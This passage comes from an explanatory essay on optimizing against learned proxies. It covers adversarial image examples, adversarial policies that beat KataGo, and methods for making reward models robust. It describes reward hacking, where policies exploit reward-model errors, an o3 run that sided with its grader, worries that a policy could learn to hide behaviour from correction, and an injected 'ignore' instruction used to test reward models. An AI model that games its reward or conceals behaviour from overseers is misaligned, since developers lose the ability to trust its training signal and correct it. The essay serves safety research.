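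| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | A high average proxy score | The average logarithm of the density ratio | No |
| Planner choosing actions | The plan with the highest predicted score | What its actions can bring about | No, and people may not understand the outcome |

Distance in pixels compares two images, whereas KL divergence compares two sources of outputs. A small distance in one can be a huge distance in the other. Suppose a camera takes repeated pictures of the same scene, each with 3,072 pixel values, and adds independent Gaussian noise of size $s$ to every value. If an attacker adds a fixed pattern $\delta$ to each picture, the KL divergence between the altered pictures and the originals is

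$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2s^2}.$$

With camera noise of 0.02, a pattern that shifts every value by one brightness step out of 255 gives a KL divergence of 59 nats. Best-of-n would need about $10^{26}$ draws to move that far. A shift of 8 steps, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, gives about 3,800 nats. People would hardly notice the pattern, but the camera would almost never produce it by chance, which is also why random noise is harmless to image classifiers.

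A small KL divergence can also allow large differences in text. A policy that writes only the higher-scoring half of its original answers has a KL divergence of just 0.69 nats from the original policy, but those answers can differ from one another in every word. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in an answer may barely affect its probability and still make it dangerously wrong. A KL limit keeps the policy's typical output familiar but doesn't fix its quality, so evaluators can't reuse their judgment of an old answer for a new one.

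Small-perturbation attacks are too pessimistic a model of best-of-n, which would almost never sample the precise patterns these attacks depend on. They are too optimistic a model of a planner, whose actions may lead to situations unlike anything in the training data. Reinforcement learning falls between the two, depending on how far the KL penalty lets the policy move. A search with no KL penalty produced the gibberish that a leading reward model scored highly.

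### Robustness to one kind of change

Small-perturbation research can help against optimizers only if the robustness it produces carries over to other kinds of search. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken that defense within that limit.

Gilmer and colleagues let an attack change anything in an image of a digit except the digit and its immediate surroundings. People could still read the digits, but the classifier got all of them wrong. In a second test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack didn't use the network's weights or training data, and it typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

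Training on larger changes would not solve this. The images with altered backgrounds are numerically so far from the originals that a limit wide enough to include them would also include images of other digits. A classifier can't give the same answer for every image within that limit and still tell a 3 from a 7.

Poursaeed and colleagues found classifier errors among realistic images, with no limit on how much the pixels changed. They used an image generator with separate controls for style, such as colors and viewpoint, and for random fine detail. They adjusted these controls by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Causing any wrong answer, rather than a specific one, usually took 2 to 10 steps. Human raters found the results hard to distinguish from natural images. The attack also got past certified defenses, which doesn't contradict their proofs because those cover only small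 changes to each image.

One way to get meaningful pictures from feature visualization is to restrict the search to a generator's outputs. Here the same restriction didn't prevent errors, so keeping an optimizer close to realistic inputs isn't always enough to prevent them. But adding the pictures found this way to the training data raised the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas training on small changes usually lowers it. Making a classifier robust to realistic changes may therefore reduce its ordinary accuracy less than making it robust to small ones.

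### Pictures made with robust classifiers

Other experiments suggest that training on small changes does help against a longer search. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, took an adversarially trained classifier and changed an image's pixels to maximize its score for a chosen category. This produced recognizable pictures of the category, whereas the same process with ordinary classifiers mostly produces noise or abstract patterns. The robust classifier could also fill in missing parts of a picture, sharpen a blurry one, turn one kind of object into another, and convert rough edits into realistic details. It was trained only to classify, and none of these tasks used a separate image generator.

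Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a similar difference inside the networks. They could approximately reconstruct an image from only a robust network's internal response to it. They could also visualize the network's individual features without the restrictions that feature visualization normally needs. In an ordinary network, two pictures that produce the same internal response may look completely different to people.

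A likely reason is that a long search consists of many small steps. Adversarial training makes the network ignore faint patterns that a small step could reverse, so each step has to change something more substantial, such as fur or the outline of a wing. Tsipras and colleagues had already observed that a robust classifier's gradients highlight features people recognize.

Robustness also helps when a classifier steers a generator. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier's gradients to guide an image generator toward a category, and a robust classifier produced better images than an ordinary one. Planners that combine a model of plausible plans with a learned scoring model might benefit similarly.

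These results resemble optimization against a reward model more closely than most attacks do, because the search maximizes a score instead of looking for errors. They are also consistent with the failures on digits. A classifier can give its highest scores to good examples and still make errors elsewhere. In that case, an optimizer would do much less harm than an attacker.

But the evidence is limited to pictures of objects, where people can see at a glance whether the search succeeded. Being recognizable is also a low standard, since a dog in a picture can be recognizable and still have a fifth leg, just as a plan can look right overall and still have a fatal flaw. For text, researchers would first have to decide which changes count as small, then have someone check that those changes don't affect an answer's quality.

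### Go, where only the rules limit the adversary

The board game Go requires neither a norm nor human judges, because an adversary may play any legal move and the rules determine who has won. Similar tests exist for models that generate game moves as text-like sequences. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), one adversary picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

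KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. A tree search then looks ahead for moves that lead to good estimates, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. The estimate is a learned proxy for who will win, and the search optimizes it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they had no access to its weights. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing, and this adversary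 lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

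The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without help from a computer, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

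The same adversary beat two other superhuman programs without any training against them, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an adversary that loses to amateurs should practically never beat a superhuman program. People have since beaten several more programs with the ring method, so the weakness isn't specific to KataGo.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

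In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its practice games. The resulting networks soon beat the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each one.

| Version attacked | Adversary wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary wins with more search |
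|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | – | 42% at 65,536 |
| New program with a vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The adversaries trained for different lengths of time, so a higher number in a later row doesn't mean the defense got worse.

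For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. The final KataGo could beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The same adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense had made attacks harder without preventing them. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

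Most Go programs use a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighboring areas. Some people had suspected that this design made large rings hard to recognize. The new program used a vision transformer instead and had the same weakness, which suggests that the cause lies in learning by self-play or in deep learning more generally.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer suggested that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn each kind separately. Rings can vary in size, in the groups inside and around them, and in how close each group is to capture, so the number of combinations is enormous. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to them. Each adversary finds one or two of the many weak spots, and its training doesn't reward it for finding the rest.

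One adversary found a weakness that didn't involve rings. It made the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The rule almost never matters, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, so ignoring it barely hurts the network's average performance. Because the mistake shows up within two or three moves, extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings.

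Go should be a favorable case for robustness. The programs play far better than humans, the adversary has few possible moves, and better defense doesn't conflict with better play. Training still left such weaknesses, which is good evidence that even superhuman average performance doesn't ensure robustness.

The Go results are weaker evidence about an optimizer that only seeks high scores. KataGo's own search optimizes the same estimate of winning, yet self-play seldom led to rings of stones. An adversary found them because it was trained to beat KataGo. The results are therefore most relevant to a system that gains by exploiting a learned model's errors, such as a policy trained against a reward model.

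### Go results from 2026

The Chinese Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. The confusing moves he described, which a program follows to its defeat, resemble the ring method, but the report doesn't describe a test on a current program.

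In a July 2026 match, KataGo lost a game to strong ordinary play rather than to an exploit. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won the match two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won that game by choosing an opening that left less room for fighting and then protecting his lead.

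In August 2026, KataGo's developers began moving its self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger than the earlier ones. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply directly to the new networks. Their own transformer was weaker than KataGo, but its losses to the ring attack suggest that switching to transformers won't be enough by itself to stop the attack.

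## Whether a proxy can be repaired while it is being optimized

KataGo was still vulnerable to new adversaries after nine rounds of attack and defense, so repeated repair may never make a learned model robust to every search. But a reward model might not need that much robustness. If people keep judging the policy's new answers and developers retrain the reward model on those judgments, each version has to withstand only the optimization that happens before the next version replaces it.

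### Relabeling the policy's new answers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this argument in 2023 in response to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who co-wrote the essay, debated it with him.

Greenblatt argues that when reinforcement learning finds a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, such answers start to appear among those that people label. The labelers rate them poorly, retraining lowers their scores, and the policy shifts to other answers. The reward model therefore only has to be right about what the current policy tends to write, not about every possible input. Greenblatt concludes that a fragile reward model requires extra labels but doesn't make training unsafe.

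The density-ratio bound shows how much relabeling could help. Suppose the reward model's mean error on the current policy's answers is 0.01, and training makes no answer more than 10 times as likely before people label a new batch. The mean error is then at most 0.1. If retraining brings it back to 0.01 on the new policy's answers, the same limit applies to the next round. After six such rounds, some answers could be a million times as likely as at the start, with the mean error never exceeding 0.1. If the reward model were never updated, the bound for the same change would be 10,000.

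Relabeling can also catch flaws that are too rare for an ordinary test. If each round of optimization makes a flaw ten times more common, a flaw that starts in one answer in a million appears in one in a thousand after three rounds, and a sample of 10,000 labeled answers will include about ten examples. By then the policy has produced some flawed answers, so relabeling works only if a few of them do little harm.

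People also have to recognize the flaw. Greenblatt agreed that the labelers must not be fooled by the AI, but considered that a separate problem from the reward model's robustness.

Gleave largely accepted the argument for plain RLHF. At worst, he thought, the policy would jump from one overrated kind of answer to another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He was less sure that the number of labels needed would stay manageable. Suppose answers have 20 traits, each present or absent, which gives about a million combinations. A reward model that learns about each trait separately might need a few corrections per trait, but one that has to learn every combination separately would need about a million. Adversarial training with practical amounts of computing power still leaves models vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the adversarial training implicit in RLHF would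 do better.

Greenblatt replied that RLHF already worked with an affordable number of labels and seemed to need fewer as models grew. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix failures that make their products worse. The finding that useful optimization grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons doesn't settle this, because it concerns answers from a fixed policy.

Greenblatt also pointed out that direct preference optimization needs no separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in a less visible form. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in quality with such methods, which supports Gleave's suspicion.

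Gleave worried mainly that if training rewards harmful behavior for a while, part of the policy may come to work against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might train it to hide better. Greenblatt doubted that occasional exploitation of a reward model would have much effect on how a policy generalizes. Højmark and colleagues studied an o3 run in which the model sided more with its grader as training went on. This is some evidence for Gleave's concern, but the study didn't test whether exploiting a learned reward model caused the change.

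Gleave suggested a way to avoid rewarding the wrong behavior at all. Developers would train the policy for a while, have people label the results, and retrain the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the training with the corrected reward model, continuing only once people approved of the results. This would take more labels and computing power than ordinary RLHF, and Gleave proposed using the difference to measure the extra resources a fragile reward model requires.

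The two disagreed more about tasks that people can't judge unaided. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people evaluate such work, for example by pointing out errors. Greenblatt thought his argument applied there too. Gleave replied that the correction stops working if people can't recognize the error and the AI helpers can also be fooled. He thought teaching the helpers to answer "I don't know" on strange inputs might work better, but nobody had yet found a reliable way to detect adversarial examples.

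### Low-stakes and high-stakes errors

Whether relabeling is enough depends partly on how much harm an error can do before anyone corrects it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, crediting Paul Christiano, divides the alignment problem into giving good feedback on actions that are hard to judge and preventing rare failures that would be catastrophic.

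Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He states the goal as a limit on how much worse the system does than an aligned one over $T$ decisions. Leaving out a constant, the limit is

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T},$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can matter and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. If $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 1,000, the average loss per decision is at most about 0.1 after 100 million decisions and 0.01 after 10 billion. The average keeps falling because the total grows only with the square root of $T$. But if one decision can do a billion units of harm, the limit after 10 billion decisions is still 10 million per decision, which guarantees nothing useful.

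This result assumes that the feedback is correct. The proof covers only models simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming.

The relabeling argument is convincing for low-stakes errors that people can recognize, but much weaker for a planner whose first mistake could be irreversible. It also fails when nobody corrects the proxy, as with a fixed filter that decides which actions a deployed system may take. Greenblatt himself noted that a reward model that always gave very bad outputs poor scores would be valuable as such a filter, since it could block catastrophic actions.

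### Christiano's list of ways to prevent rare failures

In 2018, Christiano listed three approaches to improving a system's worst-case behavior. He had dropped a form of ensembling from an earlier version of the list because he had become too pessimistic about it. He hoped mainly to prevent failures in which a system competently does something harmful, rather than every kind of mistake. He also thought the methods were much more likely to work if the overseer was smarter than the system it was checking.

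The first approach is adversarial training on inputs that cause a catastrophe, but some failures may be too rare to find. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. Searching a thousand times as long would then uncover only about ten more failures, and the system could still encounter others in the world.

Verification means trying to prove that no input can make the system behave badly. This requires an exact definition of bad behavior, and developers use learned proxies because they can't write one. Christiano suggested using a slow but reliable model of the overseer's judgment as the definition, and proving that a faster model agrees with it closely enough.

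Transparency means examining how the system works internally. Christiano argued that competent harmful behavior needs abilities that the system acquired in training, so the parts responsible must have been active on some of the training data. Researchers might find those parts by examining the system on that data, without knowing which unusual input would trigger the failure. But he warned against repeatedly training away whatever they find this way, since that could leave only the failures that people can't understand.

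In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. People then searched for injuries it missed, some using a software tool that suggested edits. Training on the failures they found roughly doubled the time needed to find another, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A person with the tool could still fool the classifier in about half an hour, so it was far from reliable enough for catastrophic risks.

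### Training a reward model on its own failures

Bukharin and colleagues apply adversarial training to reward models. Their attack, which uses disagreement between two reward models, trains a policy to maximize

$$R_1(x,a)-\lambda R_2(x,a)$$

as long as $R_1$, the score from the target model, is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt. $R_2$ is the other model's score, and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. The heavy weight on $R_2$ matters because it steers the search toward bad answers, not just answers that one model likes more than the other does. With equal weights, the attack's success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

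The attack worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the answers it found were worse than ordinary ones in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

To repair a reward model, the researchers pair each adversarial answer with an above-average ordinary one and label the ordinary one as better, which requires no new human judgments. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

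Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the repaired reward models by ordinary reinforcement learning. The policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. In the simulated test, however, their best quality was only slightly higher. The main benefit was a later drop in quality, which helps developers who don't know when to stop training.

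The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs were too similar to one another. The researchers tested the repaired models against their own attack and normal training, but not against a different kind of search, such as the one that found high-scoring gibberish.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang) uses the reward model to guide the search for its own errors. A language model trained on the preference data proposes likely next tokens for a good answer, and the search picks those that lower the reward model's score. This produces good answers that the reward model underrates. To find bad answers that it overrates, the search uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. The failures found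 for 5% of the training pairs are then added to the training data, and the reward model is retrained.

The retrained models were 35% to 45% more robust on average to edits such as padding, repeated phrases and misspelled harmful words. Policies optimized against the retrained models by best-of-16, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization were about as good as those optimized against the original models. So the repair did little harm to ordinary use, but best-of-16 is a weak search.

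### Training for consistency under rewording

A reward model should give similar scores to two answers that say the same thing in different words. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying 28 kinds of changes to the benchmark RewardBench, on which the best reward models scored 95% or more. The changes, which included paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, should not have affected which answer was better.

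Accuracy often fell sharply, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's math problems, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to rely on the format, a non-robust feature that an optimizer could easily copy.

Wu and colleagues' repair starts from answers with human quality ratings. They have a language model paraphrase each answer $a$ as $\tilde a$ and train the reward model $r$ to minimize

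$$\big(r(x,a)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,a)-r(x,\tilde a)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$ sets the importance of consistency. The first term keeps the scores accurate. Without it, a reward model could be perfectly consistent by giving every answer the same score.

On RewardBench's difficult conversations, the changes lowered a standard reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%. The model trained for consistency was less accurate on the original conversations, at 66.4%, but more accurate on the altered ones, at 57.7%. Robust image classifiers usually show the same kind of tradeoff.

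Training on paraphrases also helped with changes very different from paraphrasing. One change put the better answer in front of the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. A standard reward model then chose correctly 28.2% of the time, while one trained on paraphrases did so 65.8% of the time. This is encouraging because developers can't list every change an optimizer might make.

Wu and colleagues tested the repaired model with best-of-64, a search of about 3.2 nats, and by fine-tuning a policy on the answers that best-of-64 selected. Language-model judges preferred the results to those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The researchers didn't use reinforcement learning and designed the changes without searching for a particular model's weaknesses. They expect attacks trained against a specific model to do more damage.

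### Updating the reward model from the policy

Another way to save labels is to have the reward model adjust automatically as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing an answer. A small added component combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the answer.

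After each policy update, the method treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It then trains the added component and the final scoring layer on these pairs, using the policy's latest hidden states. A second term in the loss spreads the scores further apart, since answers to the same prompt tend to become more alike during training.

The researchers tested this with two reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and GRPO, which both compare an answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter policy, the win rate on a public chatbot benchmark rose from 30.2% with a fixed reward model to 38.2%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states evidently carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from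 72.3% to 78.6%.

These gains are substantial, but nothing outside the method corrects the reward model. If the reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer, the update treats that answer as preferred and may strengthen the error. Access to hidden states also gives the policy a new way to influence its score. The main experiments show better results under ordinary training, but they don't show robustness to a stronger optimizer because they don't include an attack designed to exploit either weakness.

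### Discounting unreliable rewards

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and make the policy rely less on its doubtful scores. In methods such as GRPO, the advantage measures how far an answer's score is above or below the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If errors in the reward model give the advantage the wrong sign, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

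Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how easily each sign could change. A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of features $h$ and multiplies them by the weights of its last layer. The smallest change to those weights that reverses the sign of the advantage $A$ has size

$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|_2},$$

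where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. The method then multiplies the answer's advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error in the weights that it guards against.

Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the first answer's features are at a distance of 2 from the average, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and the method reduces the answer's advantage to 60% of its original value. If the second answer's features are at a distance of 10, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes that answer less likely even though it scored above average. An unusual answer therefore needs a larger lead in score before training makes it more likely.

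In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time when the policy was trained with this method, compared with 21% for the standard method, Dr.GRPO. The advantage was smaller for most larger policies, and with one 1.5-billion-parameter policy the method did no better than the standard one. The researchers used the gold model to choose the settings for every method they compared, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

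Ono and colleagues also tried heavier optimization by weakening the KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.005 or 0.01, their method gave better results than the standard one. With a penalty of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both methods. Discounting doubtful rewards allows more optimization but doesn't remove the need to limit it. The method also can't detect an error that persists when the weights change slightly, such as a strong preference, learned from the data, for long answers.

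### Protein design

Protein designers have used a learned proxy whose results they can check in the laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and networks such as AlphaFold2 predict the shape from the sequence. Designers search for a sequence that the network confidently predicts will fold into the shape they want, then make the protein and test whether it folds as predicted.

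In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) repeatedly mutated random sequences to improve AlphaFold2's predictions for them. The resulting designs scored well with AlphaFold2, but most failed in the laboratory, where bacteria produced little usable protein. The researchers then kept the designed shapes and used a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for them. Many of these proteins worked, and the seven crystal structures the researchers determined closely matched the designs. The original search had found good shapes, but its sequences had apparently scored well because of errors in AlphaFold2.

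BindCraft, which Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues described in 2025, builds this kind of correction into the design of proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell.

1. It uses AlphaFold2's gradients to find a protein that the network predicts will bind to the target.
2. A version of ProteinMPNN rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target.
3. A version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins predicts the result again, and a separate program checks it using physics-based measures.
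4. The laboratory tests the designs that pass.

Between 10% and 100% of the BindCraft designs tested bound to their targets, depending on the target. Earlier methods often had success rates well below 1%, so designers had to test thousands of proteins. BindCraft's success rates can't be compared directly with Wicky and colleagues' results, because binding to a target is a different task from forming a symmetric assembly. The checks also aren't fully independent, since the two versions of AlphaFold2 share much of their architecture and training data. Still, BindCraft's results show that a proxy can be useful under gradient-based optimization when other models check its results, even though this kind of search easily fools image classifiers.

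Two features make protein design a favorable case. The laboratory measures whether a protein binds, however highly a network or a person rates the design. A protein that doesn't bind also wastes only some time and materials, so a laboratory that tests 20 designs and finds two that work can discard the other 18.
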